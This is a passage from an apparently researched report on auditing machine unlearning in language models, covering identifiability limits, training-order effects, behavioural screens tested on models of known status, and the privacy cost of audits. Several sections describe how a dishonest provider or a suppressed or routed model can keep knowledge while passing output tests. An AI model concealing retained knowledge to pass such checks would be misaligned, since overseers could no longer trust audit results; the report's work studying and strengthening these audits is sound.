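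**If the forget level is identifiable, a selector exists.** It discards every candidate whose loss is below g(X) and picks the remaining one with the smallest residual. With a level of 3.9, only model A remains, so the selector picks it. With a level of 0.5, both remain, and it picks model B because B has the smaller residual. Each choice is correct in the world with that level.

If the forget level is not identifiable, there are two worlds with the same observables but different forget levels. A fixed rule picks the same candidate in both, so if no candidate is adequate in both, no fixed rule is always right. Choosing at random doesn't fix this, because a selector that picks model A with probability p and model B otherwise is right with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other.

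A verdict on a single model has the same problem. Suppose the company deploys model B. If the register stays, model B is a retrained reference and should pass, but if the parish withdrew the register, model B still holds data it should have lost and should fail. The auditor sees the same model in both cases, so a + b = 1. Earlier in the report, that equation applied to auditors who could ask only finitely many questions, but here it applies even to one who knows every answer and every weight. Someone who knew about the parish's request could decide at once, but that is information about the retain set, and the model doesn't contain it.

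Yang and Yeung call this a failure for *inferable* facts, which are facts that a model can reconstruct from the retained data. The simplest case is a second copy. A list of every other household in the street could also let the model reconstruct the fact, and a search for "Pallow" would not find that list.

### How much does the theorem assume?

Yang and Yeung describe all three of their assumptions as strong. Two of the assumptions support the theorem, and the third gives a way to find the forget level.

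*Threshold separation* assumes that if two worlds have the same observables but different forget levels, no candidate is adequate in both. This assumption is most of the impossibility half of the theorem. The only remaining step is that a fixed rule picks the same candidate whenever the evidence is the same. The assumption is reasonable when the levels are 0.5 and 3.9, but doubtful when they are 3.90 and 3.91, because one candidate could easily be adequate in both worlds. The impossibility is therefore convincing when the levels are far apart, but the theorem shouldn't be taken to mean that every small uncertainty about the level prevents a rule from reliably picking an adequate candidate.

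*Residual soundness* requires that, among the candidates whose loss is high enough, the one with the smallest residual is close to the reference. So the pool must contain a good candidate, and choosing the smallest residual must select it. The loss test alone can't identify a good candidate, because a model that suppresses the address more strongly than the reference does will also pass. Yang and Yeung assume that nobody built the candidates to achieve a low residual, but a strategic provider that knew the test would have a strong incentive to do so.

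*Counterfactual exchangeability* requires a known formula that turns the original model's losses on never-learned facts into the reference's loss on the deleted ones. Yang and Yeung suggest using the mean. As they state it, the assumption also requires the formula to give the forget level when applied to the original model's losses on the deleted facts. The mean can't do that if the original model has learned those facts, because its losses on them will be low. Their proof doesn't use this second requirement, so the result holds without it.

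The remaining assumption is plausible for arbitrary facts that nothing else in the data hints at. If the original model's average loss on addresses it never saw is 3.9, a model that never saw Edith's address should have a loss of about 3.9 on it. But the rule also gives 3.9 when the register stays in the retain set. It would then fail model B, which was actually retrained without the deleted data, and pass model A, which has lost information it should have kept. Yang and Yeung's screen rejected every candidate for this reason on TOFU, a benchmark where the remaining data make the deleted facts easier to guess.

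They propose detecting such cases by estimating a fact's *headroom*, which is the reference's loss on the fact minus the original model's. If the original model gives Edith's address with 90% probability, the headroom is 3.8 when the register is gone and 0.4 when it stays. To estimate headroom without the reference, they take a base model that has not learned the facts, put the supporting evidence in its prompt, and use its loss in place of the reference's. In a controlled experiment with five degrees of inferability, the estimates ranked the cases almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). The average error was 1.7 nats, a factor of about 5.5 in probability.

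That is accurate enough to separate 3.8 from 0.4 in most cases. However, the auditor has to know which evidence to put in the prompt, and in Edith's case the auditor doesn't know whether the register is still in the training data. So the method helps somebody who can search the retain set, but not an outsider who has only the model's answers.

### The reference moves too

The theorem compares candidates with one retrained reference, although retraining gives a different model each time. Suppose the company retrains twice on the same retain set with fresh randomness. The second model's loss on the address is as likely to fall below the first one's as above it. If the first model is the reference, the definition of adequacy therefore rejects an honestly retrained model about half the time. A workable test needs a tolerance, which Yang and Yeung add in their experiments.

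Retraining may not remove all of a page's influence either. *Forget Unlearning* (2023) points out that people may decide what to delete after seeing a published model, which makes the records in a database depend on one another. Suppose the model reveals Edith's address, and three alarmed neighbours in Coopers Yard have their own pages removed. Edith's page is deleted later and the company retrains. The new model was not trained on Edith's page, but the neighbours' pages are missing from its training data because of hers. Someone who notices that the model can answer questions about every lane in the village except Coopers Yard could draw conclusions from the gap.

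The order of training matters as well. Companies usually train language models in stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on safety. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether unlearning can work when that order is unknown. They say that an unlearned model achieves *retrain equivalence* if the average squared difference between its predictions and the retrained model's is below a set tolerance. They consider *local* methods (such as gradient ascent), which use only gradients on the forget set.

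Their theorem is about linear regression with more parameters than data. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then go through the same gradient ascent. The case of a single weight θ and a single forgotten example shows what happens. If the loss is (θ − y)², each step of ascent changes θ to

$$\theta+2\eta(\theta-y).$$

The gap between the two models grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per step. With η = 0.1, it reaches about 38 times its original size after 20 steps. In the general case, the squared difference between the models' predictions also grows exponentially, so the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

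This theorem deserves only limited weight, for two reasons. First, gradient ascent on a squared loss pushes any model that doesn't fit the forget set perfectly further from fitting it with every step, so after enough steps neither model would match any retrained model. Second, the argument assumes that both models have the same retrained target. If the company retrained in the original order of stages, each model would have its own target, and the gap between the two models would no longer rule out each matching its own.

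The experiments are more informative because they cover only one pass of unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models on four datasets, varying only the position of the dataset that taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. They then unlearned that dataset. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals.

| Position of the safety data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
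|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

In the Qwen model that learned the safety data last, the refusals became more likely. Across five models and three unlearning methods, the most recently learned data was forgotten most slowly in 13 of 15 combinations. The order of training also affected whether the lost probability moved to paraphrases of the refusals or to something else, and an auditor who tests only the original wording could not tell which had happened.

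A company therefore can't cite a method's success on one model as evidence that it worked on another with a different training history, and the auditor usually doesn't know that history. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, that prepare for deletion during training, or that come with a proof.

### Why a proof has to know how the model was trained

A provider trying to avoid these problems would gain very little from a proof that its unlearning method works on any model, whatever the model's history, as Gunn (2026) shows in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*.

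As before, D is the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. The method U receives the trained model, D and F, but no information about A. Gunn counts it as unlearning for A if some procedure Ā, which never sees F, produces nearly the same distribution of models:

$$U(A(D),D,F)\;\approx\;\bar A(D\setminus F).$$

Suppose that this holds for every training procedure. The proof invents an awkward one:

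1. Choose a page z that is not in D. Procedure B returns a blank model if its data include z, and otherwise does exactly what A does.
2. Train with B on D and then unlearn F. Since z is absent, U starts from the ordinary trained model. Its output must be close to B̄(D∖F).
3. Train with B on D plus z, and then unlearn F plus z. This time U starts from a blank model. The data left over are again D∖F, so the output must again be close to B̄(D∖F).
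4. The two outputs are therefore close to each other.

So the method does about as well starting from a blank model as from the trained one. Any useful knowledge in its output must come from the data it reads while running, so it might as well be retraining. Gunn calls earlier methods whose proofs ignore the training procedure "essentially re-training in disguise" in the settings where those proofs apply.

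How much this rules out depends on what "close" means. With (ε, 0)-unlearning, the argument uses the guarantee twice, so the two outputs' probabilities may differ by up to a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.22, and the trained model contributes almost nothing to the output. At ε = 5 it is about 22,000, and the proposition hardly restricts the method. The proof also requires the guarantee to cover the strange procedure B, so it doesn't apply to a guarantee for one known training procedure and may not apply to one for a narrow family of procedures.

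Gunn's result therefore allows proofs of unlearning, as long as they use facts about how the company trained the model. An auditor who relies on such a proof has to establish those facts from evidence other than the model's answers.

### Which claim does each limit affect?

Forging affects the origin claim. It doesn't help anyone extract the address, and a model can contain no trace of the address even if its owner can't prove where the weights came from. Yang and Yeung's theorem affects what an auditor can infer about knowledge. Finding the address in a model doesn't show whether the company failed to delete the newsletter or the retained data supplied the address. The results on training order and on proofs bear on the knowledge claim, because they affect whether "the company ran this method" implies "the model has forgotten".

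Proof that a model was trained without a document doesn't show that the model lacks the information in it. Even if the company retrains from scratch and keeps records that prove the newsletter wasn't used, the model may have learned Edith's address from the parish register.

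## How do behavioural tests perform on models whose status is known?

An audit of a model's answers can, in principle, miss knowledge the model has retained. Researchers can measure how often real tests miss it by building models whose training history they know, running a test on them and counting the wrong verdicts.

Yang and Yeung did this with invented facts, each linking a made-up subject to a made-up object, so no model could have been trained on them before. They took a small open language model, the *base model*, and trained it further on eight such facts mixed with text from Wikipedia to produce the *injected model*. Four of the facts were the forget set and the other four belonged to the retain set. Yang and Yeung then repeated the training without the forget set to get a matched retrained reference. Without the retained facts, the task would be trivial, because anyone could delete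 the forget set perfectly by going back to the base model.

The experiment used nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds for each model, making 45 combinations, or *cells*. In every cell, four or five unlearning methods were applied to the injected model at four settings each, which produced 820 unlearned candidates in total.

The measurements use the loss from the previous section, the *negative log-likelihood* −ln p of the right answer. The unit is the *nat*, named after the natural logarithm, and each extra nat divides that probability by about 2.7.

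### Old wordings and new ones

Yang and Yeung found that grading the candidates by how closely their answers match the reference's on questions from training and unlearning favours the wrong models. When they reworded the same facts, the candidates that had looked adequate had losses 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, which means they were still giving the forgotten answers about 17 times too much probability.

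The unlearning methods are part of the reason. Gradient ascent and other methods that train against a loss mostly suppressed the wordings used in that loss. Methods that edit the weights more directly made models forget the facts across wordings, but also damaged facts the models were meant to retain.

*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found the same weakness on RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people. Changing the form of the prompts brought out knowledge that plain questions had missed, and the method with the best results on plain questions did much worse. On TOFU, a benchmark of made-up author biographies, the changes had almost no effect. The paper suggests that because TOFU's facts are fictitious, the unlearning method has direct access to the questions it needs to target. If that is right, experiments with invented facts may make unlearning look more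 thorough than it would be for a real person whose address appears in many forms. This caution also applies to Yang and Yeung's facts, since they taught each one in only three phrasings.

### Comparing forgotten facts with facts nobody taught

Yang and Yeung's screen needs no retrained reference. It uses new wordings and compares the forgotten facts with *control facts*, invented facts of the same kind that no model in the experiment was trained on.

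1. For every forgotten fact and every control fact, take the candidate's loss and subtract the base model's loss.
2. Rank all of these changes from lowest to highest.
3. Reject the candidate if the forgotten facts rank significantly lower than the control facts.

Suppose the loss on Edith's address is 3.9 for the base model and 0.9 for the deployed model, a change of −3.0. On an invented address for an invented villager, the losses are 4.1 and 4.4, a change of +0.3. If the loss drops much more on Edith's address than on a whole list of invented ones, the deployed model has probably learned her address somewhere.

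Subtracting the base model's loss accounts for some answers being easier to guess than others. The test also uses the candidate's losses on the control facts because a damaged model has high losses on everything, and an auditor who looked only at the forgotten facts could mistake the damage for forgetting.

To run the screen, the auditor has to see the probability that the model assigns to an answer of the auditor's choosing, which a chat window doesn't show. The auditor also needs the base model, or a similar model that never learned the facts. A company that trained its model from scratch on web text that included the newsletter may have no such model.

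### How many facts does the screen need?

Suppose there are m forgotten facts and k control facts. If the model learned neither group, the forgotten facts are equally likely to take any m of the m + k places in the ranking. The strongest possible evidence of retained knowledge puts them in the m lowest places. By chance, this happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+k}{m}},$$

so the test can never produce a smaller p-value, however blatantly the model remembers.

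Testing many candidates at once also raises the risk of a false alarm. Yang and Yeung use Holm's correction, which rejects nothing among K candidates unless the smallest p-value is at most α/K, where α is the significance level. The screen can therefore reject a candidate only if

$$\binom{m+k}{m}\;\ge\;\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the right side is 400. With four forgotten facts and four control facts, the left side is only 70. A screen of that size could not reject any candidate, so it rejected none of the 820. With 16 control facts instead of four, the left side rises to 4,845, and the larger screen rejected 498 of the same candidates.

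Someone who ran only the smaller version could truthfully have reported that all 820 models passed, but this would not have been evidence of forgetting, because no model could fail that test.

The easiest way to satisfy the bound is to add control facts, which takes only a few more queries. Adding forgotten facts would change what the model learns in the first place. For one model and one fact, as in Edith's case, the condition becomes k + 1 ≥ 20, so the auditor needs at least 19 invented addresses. With exactly 19, the screen rejects the model only if Edith's address has the lowest change of all 20. Meeting the bound makes rejection possible, but the test may still miss a faint trace.

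### Verdicts on models with a known history

To check the screen, Yang and Yeung ran it on models whose status they knew by construction. They wrote a separate set of question wordings for this test, kept it sealed until then and used it once.

| Model | What it retains | Cells in which the screen accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected model | all the forgotten facts, openly | 0 of 45 |
| Routed model | all the forgotten facts, but a clean model answers questions about them | 10 of 45 |
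| Suppressed model | all the forgotten facts, but it rates the answers as unlikely | 28 of 45 |
| Retrained reference | none of them | 44 of 45 |

They also blended the weights of the injected model and the reference. The larger the reference's share, the more often the screen accepted the blend, as it should.

The 35 rejections of the routed model are a little surprising, because its answers about the forgotten subjects come from a model that never learned them and show no change from the base model. Its answers about control facts come from the injected model, whose losses drifted during training, and the screen detects the mismatch between the two groups. This is a lucky side effect of the drift, which did not expose the routed model in the other ten cells.

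The screen is much weaker against suppression because it flags only answers that are too likely, so a model that makes them too unlikely passes. Yang and Yeung therefore added a check that the candidate's loss on the facts to be forgotten is close to the reference's. This caught most of the suppressed models, but in 12 of 45 cells the loss happened to fall within the tolerance, and the model passed every output test with its knowledge intact.

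The figure of 12 overstates how well output testing works in one respect, because the added check needs the retrained reference. An auditor without one has only the screen, which accepted the suppressed model 28 times. Also, nobody had tuned the suppression to the test in each cell. A disconnected side branch like the one in the previous section would escape every output test, and Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that any network can be given one.

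The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on which bad model the auditor is worried about. By the formula (1 − b)/a, passing the screen multiplies the odds that the model has forgotten by about 4.4 if the alternative is the routed model, and by only 1.6 if it is the suppressed one. For the injected model, the measured false-acceptance rate is zero, which would make the multiplier infinite, but 45 cells can't establish a rate of exactly zero. If the cells were independent, the true rate could be as high as 6.4% with 95% confidence, and a pass would multiply the odds by at least 15. The cells are not really independent, since there are only nine kinds of model. Counting each kind once raises the limit to 28.3% and lowers the multiplier to about 3.5. (Yang and Yeung give the same two limits for another result that had no failures in 45 cells.)

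Of the 322 candidates from ordinary unlearning methods that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. For the median passing model, the gap between the forgotten facts and the control facts was 1.93 nats, a factor of about seven in probability. Some of that gap comes from models that gave the forgotten answers a much lower probability than a model that had never learned them would.

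All of these rates come from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and from four forgotten facts per cell. Four facts are enough to detect a model that remembers them well, but they give the test little power to detect small remnants. The experiment also doesn't show how the rates would change in a much larger model that had read a fact hundreds of times in different documents. Yang and Yeung kept the models small because every cell needed its own retrained reference.

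### Tests that a correct deletion fails

Yang and Yeung originally combined the screen with two fixed thresholds. The loss on the retained facts and the residual after reteaching the model the forgotten facts could each be at most 0.5 nats. Only three of the 820 candidates met all the conditions, which looks like strong evidence that unlearning hardly ever works.

The retrained reference met all of the same conditions in only one of 45 cells. It usually passed the screen (43 times with this set of wordings), but it met the threshold for retained facts in only 11 cells and the threshold for relearning in seven. A test with these thresholds has a false-rejection rate of 98%, so we can infer almost nothing about the 817 candidates from their failure.

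The thresholds were too strict for any model in the experiment. The injected model had been trained on the retained facts and had lost none of them, but it met the first threshold in only four cells. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats, a probability of about 30%, while the threshold required about 61%. Yang and Yeung abandoned the thresholds, following a rule for interpreting this check that they had fixed before running it.

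Instead, they measured each candidate against the reference and allowed for the differences between rebuilds described at the start of the report. They had estimated these differences from three rebuilds in one cell per family. The differences ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 nats (a factor of 19 in probability) in the noisiest.

Under the new criteria, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. These passes depend heavily on the tolerance. Of the 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the noisiest retraining and therefore the most generous tolerance. When Yang and Yeung applied the steadiest family's tolerance to all families, only four candidates passed. Each tolerance was estimated from three retraining runs, so it could be quite inaccurate. Qwen was also one of the two families that accounted for most of the suppressed models that passed every output test.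 When the reference varies a lot, it is hard to reject an honest deletion fairly and easier for a concealed one to pass.

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder trace one such false rejection, the retrained model with an AUC of 0.257 mentioned earlier, to the choice of comparison group. The membership metric compared the forget set, which came from books the original language model had probably read before the experiment began, with a group of books it probably had not read. The metric was therefore partly detecting that older difference. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison group from the same pool as the forget set, the retrained model's AUC rose to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and tried it on only one combination of model and dataset, but the diagnosis is convincing for that case.

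A score near chance can mislead in the opposite direction. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, where the retrained model did score close to 0.5, Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven strengths, combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Four of the strengths brought the membership score into the chance range, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have recorded them as successes. But all four also wrecked the model, whose *perplexity* on the retain set (e raised to the average loss per token) was between 13 and 49 million times what it had been.

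They therefore required a model to pass three checks at once: the membership score, a change in loss concentrated on the forget set, and preserved quality on other text. Exact retraining passed all three on the abstracts in each of three runs. None of the configurations they tried from three approximate methods did. Small changes in loss can also arise without any deletion. In one control, a routine update on new data moved the loss on the forget set 13% as far as retraining did.

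### When the remaining data supply the answer

Yang and Yeung found their most extreme false rejections on the TOFU benchmark, where the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model with a published version retrained without a tenth of the benchmark, and compared 40 forgotten questions with 40 new ones. The combinatorial bound was not an obstacle, since there are about 10²³ ways to arrange 40 facts among 80 places.

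The retrained model's loss was between 0.5 and 2 nats on the forgotten questions, while losses on the new questions were around 8. The biographies share a style, so a model trained on most of them can give a fairly good answer about an author who was not in its training data. This is the inferable case from the previous section, in which the screen requires more forgetting than a correct deletion achieves.

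*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images as well as text. The retrained model still got 77–85% of the forget-set questions right, because the retained data implied some of the answers. Driving accuracy down to zero would therefore move a model away from the correct target. Of 170 models that still worked properly, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model's accuracy scores, but 159 had moved further from it internally. Shuffling the answer options also revealed knowledge that low accuracy had hidden.

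An auditor could use the headroom estimate from the previous section to identify and avoid such cases. Its average error of 1.7 nats is large, but the screen's standard on TOFU was at least 6 nats too high, and the estimate should be accurate enough to detect a difference of that size.

The estimate can help an auditor decide whether to run the screen at all, and Yang and Yeung use it only for that. Among facts of the same type, it did not predict how close the selected model would be to the best available model.

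### Error rates of other output tests

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) applies the same approach to twelve scores commonly used on TOFU. It compares 30 models trained on the forget-set facts, in varied formats, with 30 trained on similar text without them. For each score it reports the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it.

ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with the expected one, had an AUC of 0.79. It makes errors partly because a model can match words in the expected answer that are unrelated to the fact being tested. The best metric, Truth Ratio, compares the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of similar but false ones, and had an AUC of 0.95.

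A test with an AUC of 0.95 is less reliable for judging a single model than that figure suggests. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an auditor who set the threshold so that the error rates a and b were equal would get 12% for each with Truth Ratio and 28% with ROUGE. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model had forgotten by about 7 with Truth Ratio and about 2.5 with ROUGE.

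Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the comparison on the same benchmark, again with 30 models in each group. Their 16 output-based scores had AUCs from 0.71 to 0.95. Truth Ratio was again the best, but ROUGE fell to 0.72 and exact memorization fell from 0.90 to 0.82. At this sample size, an AUC around 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so small differences in these rankings mean little.

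The more serious limitation is that none of the 30 knowledgeable models had been trained to suppress what it had learned. They correspond to the injected model in Yang and Yeung's table, which their screen detected every time, rather than the suppressed one. A score that separates the two groups well may still fail on a model trained to suppress what it has learned.

Averages can hide failures too. Suppose a company deletes 100 people's records, and an attacker does no better than a coin toss on 95 of them but always recognises the other five. The attacker's average success rate is 52.5%, which looks like near-perfect forgetting, although five people have no protection. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack called RULI to find such records. It runs a statistical test on each record separately to measure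 how far the unlearning falls short of retraining and how much it exposes the record. On images and text, RULI succeeded more often than earlier attacks against leading unlearning methods, so earlier evaluations had underestimated the risk. A separate attack on language models, in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2025), also detected supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence.

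Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*. Their test needs neither a retrained reference nor a large collection of comparison models, and they report that it reliably separates successful from failed unlearning across ten unlearning methods and six datasets. By their test, methods based on retraining or fine-tuning can forget the target data, but methods that push the model away from the data, such as gradient ascent, only make the model worse. By the same test, methods based on second derivatives of the loss also fail, even those with a formal certificate.

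Their verdict on the last group agrees with the audits described earlier, in which Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a very large lower bound on ε for a Hessian-based update with a published proof. The two studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning, since Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set alone left ε above 80 on CIFAR-100. This is probably because the tests measure different things. Ye and colleagues, drawing on "proof of ignorance", test whether a model behaves as if it were ignorant of the target data. Sarmasarkar's auditor combines weak signals from thousands of images, which together can reveal which images the model was trained on even if it behaves ignorantly about each one. Fine-tuning may therefore satisfy the output claim without achieving (ε, δ)-unlearning.

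Ye and colleagues also describe their test as robust against fake unlearning, but this can only apply to the fakes they tried, and a provider that knows the test may produce others. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) studied this situation and found that a dishonest provider could pass both types of verification the paper examined while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

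## What does a behavioural audit reveal about the data that stays?

A model's answers depend on its retain set as well as on the data it was meant to forget. An auditor who checks whether a model has forgotten some people may therefore learn about others who never asked for deletion. Tang, Joshi and Kundu argue in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (2026) that this is unavoidable for simple models, because the queries that expose incomplete unlearning also expose who is still in the training data.

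The proof covers *convex* models, whose training loss has a single lowest point, so the data alone determine the weights. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights is an example. Suppose an addiction clinic trains such a model on 1,000 patients' records to predict who will miss an appointment, and ten former patients ask the clinic to delete theirs. Anyone who can tell that another person's record is in the training data learns that this person was a patient.

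### A provider who does half the job

Suppose honest unlearning would change the weights from θ to θ + Δ. A *partly honest* provider goes a share η of the way, to θ + ηΔ. At η = 1 the provider is honest, and at η = 0 it leaves the original model in place. The clinic might stop at η = 0.5 to keep some of the accuracy the model gained from the deleted records.

Tang and colleagues define two games that use the same transcript of n questions. Each answer is a probability plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

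- **Compliance:** The clinic applies either the full update or only a share η of it, and the auditor passes or fails the model. The error rates are a and b, as before.
- **Curiosity:** The auditor follows the rules of the audit but also uses the transcript to guess whether a particular record z is in the retain set. The advantage β is the chance of guessing "yes" when the record is there minus the chance when it isn't. An auditor who starts from even odds can guess right with probability (1 + β)/2.

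### Why one question serves both games

During training, each record pulls the weights towards values that fit it better. Write $u_F$ for the combined pull of the forget set, $u_z$ for the pull of the retained record z, and $h_x$ for the direction in which a change of weights affects the answer to question x the most. All three are gradients, rescaled to allow for how firmly the rest of the data hold each weight in place. With N training records, incomplete unlearning and the presence of z shift the answer by approximately

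$$\frac{1-\eta}{N}\,|h_x\cdot u_F| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\,|h_x\cdot u_z| .$$

The auditor's choice of question affects only $h_x$, which appears in both expressions. How strongly the two shifts are related depends on the *alignment* ρ, the cosine of the angle between $u_F$ and $u_z$. If ρ is close to 1 or −1, a question that is sensitive to the forget set is usually sensitive to z too, but if ρ is 0, a question can be sensitive to one without the other.

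Suppose the clinic's model has two weights, the ten deleted records have a combined pull of (10, 0), and the record of a remaining patient, Tom, has a pull of (3, 4). Tom's alignment is then 0.6. If the clinic applied half of the update, the answer to a question with $h_x$ = (1, 0) is off by 0.005, and Tom's record shifts the same answer by 0.003. If σ is 0.05, the auditor needs 1,083 such questions to reduce both error rates to 5%. From the same answers, an auditor who starts from even odds can guess with 84% accuracy whether Tom was a patient.

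### The theorem and its error terms

The theorem combines the alignment, the provider's honesty and the relative strength of the two pulls into one factor:

$$\kappa=\frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\|u_z\|}{\|u_F\|}.$$

For any audit whose questions don't depend on z, Tang and colleagues state that

$$\beta\;\ge\;\min(\kappa,1)\,(1-a-b)\;-\;\frac{c_1\|u_z\|B\sqrt n}{N\sigma}\;-\;\frac{c_2\sqrt n}{\sigma}\,(E_1+E_2).$$

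Here B is the typical length of $h_x$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants of about 0.8. The first error term accounts for questions that are partly sensitive to something other than the forget set. $E_1$ and $E_2$ bound the errors from treating the model's answers as linear in its weights. The proof uses Le Cam's method to get from single answers to error rates.

Tang and colleagues draw two conclusions from the leading term. If β is zero, a + b must be at least 1, so an audit can't detect anything without leaking something about an aligned record. If a and b are both zero, β must be at least the smaller of κ and 1. In Tom's case κ is 0.6, so the leading term is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the actual advantage is about 0.68.

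For a given set of questions, the leak about Tom hardly depends on η. The factor 1/(1 − η) arises because a clinic that applies 90% of the update is harder to catch than one that applies half, so the auditor has to ask more questions, and the additional answers reveal more about Tom.

The published bound has a serious weakness, because its first error term is always larger than its leading term. No audit of a partly honest provider can do better than

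$$1-a-b\;\le\;\frac{(1-\eta)\,\|u_F\|\,B\sqrt n}{N\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

apart from the linearisation error, which the last term of the theorem more than cancels. Multiplying by κ shows that the leading term is at most

$$|\rho|\,\frac{\|u_z\|B\sqrt n}{N\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

With the proof's value of $c_1$, the error term is 2 times the same fraction, and |ρ| is at most 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that β is at least some negative number, which is true of any audit. For Tom, the bound is 0.54 − 2.63 = −2.09. Tang and colleagues point out that the error terms vanish as N grows, but the leading term vanishes too. A sharper version in their proof multiplies the error term by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, but that bound can be positive only if |ρ| is above about 0.89.

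The leading term is still correct when every question points directly along the forget set's pull, as (1, 0) does. The shift from z is then κ times the shift from incomplete unlearning, and the first error term disappears. Among equally sensitive questions, these are also the most efficient for checking compliance. So the trade-off holds for the most direct audit, but the theorem does not establish it for every audit.

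### Can the auditor ask around Tom?

A question with $h_x$ = (0.8, −0.6) shows why some error term is necessary. Incomplete unlearning shifts its answer by 0.004, but Tom's record doesn't shift it, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. An auditor who asked 1,691 of these questions could reach the same error rates without learning anything about Tom.

Tang and colleagues rule this out by requiring questions that don't depend on the target record. They argue that the auditor would have to know the retained records already to avoid leaking anything about them. In the example, even knowing them would not be enough. If another patient, Ruth, has a pull of (3, −4), the questions that protect Tom let the auditor guess correctly about her 98% of the time, up from 84%. No question about a two-weight model can be insensitive to both patients. The same is true of any model whose retained records pull in every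 direction, which is common when there are many more records than weights. A large network may leave more room for questions that are insensitive to all the retained records.

The games also assume the auditor knows a lot in advance. In the curiosity game, the auditor chooses between two models that differ only in whether z was in the training data, and knows everything else, including η. Suppose the auditor doesn't know η and finds that the answers to the (1, 0) questions are off by 0.003. That could mean that Tom is in the data and the clinic is honest, or that Tom is absent and the clinic applied only 70% of the update. Repeating the question can't settle which is true. The calculated β is therefore a worst case, and a real auditor would usually learn less.

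### What the experiments found

Tang and colleagues tested the link on logistic regression with four classes of points in a plane. Across 900 combinations of retained records and forget sets, the measured ratio between the two shifts agreed well with κ. Most retained records had an alignment near zero and leaked little, but a few had a much higher κ.

κ also fell roughly in proportion to the square root of the forget set's size, so requests from individuals put aligned records at the most risk. For forget sets of up to a tenth of the data, the worst-placed record had a β of at least 0.2(1 − a − b). With 5% error rates that is 0.18, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 59%.

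In simulated audits of one chosen record, the leak consistently exceeded the theorem's leading term. The relation between a + b and β was the same for 10, 50, 100 and 500 questions. More noise lowered β but made the audit less accurate. The auditor could undo both effects by asking more questions.

For neural networks, the pattern has been observed but not proved. Tang and colleagues trained 128 networks on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, and 32 on CIFAR-10. They simulated partial honesty by running only a fraction of the unlearning epochs, then asked up to 30 randomly chosen questions. As the number of questions grew, a + b fell and β rose. At η = 0.1, ten questions easily exposed the provider. When the forget set came from a single class, the audit revealed more about the remaining members of that class, whose records are likely to be better aligned with the forget set.

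This pattern is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it may appear. More answers generally make any guess about a model more accurate, so the two curves would move together even if there were no trade-off. A stronger experiment would search for questions that detect incomplete unlearning without revealing membership.

The audits also covered only providers who scale down an update. If a provider instead suppresses the knowledge or matches the reference on the auditor's questions, the audit may reduce the privacy of patients like Tom without detecting anything.

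### How much would leak without an audit?

β compares an auditor who has the transcript with one who has no answers at all. But if the clinic offers its model to the public, anyone can ask the same questions, and the audit adds a leak only if the auditor gets something more, such as exact probabilities, a larger query budget or access to the model from before the deletion.

Access to the model from before a deletion can make it noticeably easier to tell which data was retained. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion and then queries the models from before and after, supposedly to check that it happened. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used one model's confidence distinguished retained images from unseen ones with 82–86% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Using the change in confidence between the two models raised this to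 91–94%. The models had memorised the retained images, so their confidence on those stayed steady, while their confidence on unseen images changed more.

That corresponds to a rise in β from roughly 0.7 to 0.85, so most of the leak existed before anyone compared the models. These networks also classified every retained image correctly but only 67–83% of unseen ones, which makes membership unusually easy to detect.

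Unlearning may increase the leak even without an audit. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026), an attack on a CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 80.27% of retained images as training data before the deletion and 90.87% after full retraining. These figures count only retained images, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images as training data whether or not the model was trained on them.

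### Would a trusted auditor or a private protocol help?

A trusted auditor would learn just as much about Tom but would be expected not to misuse the information. The auditor could publish only "pass" or "fail" and destroy the transcript. A regulator already entitled to see the clinic's records would learn little about membership from the audit. Tom would still depend on the auditor's discretion, which may be acceptable when the auditor is a regulator but hardly when it is someone anyone can hire.

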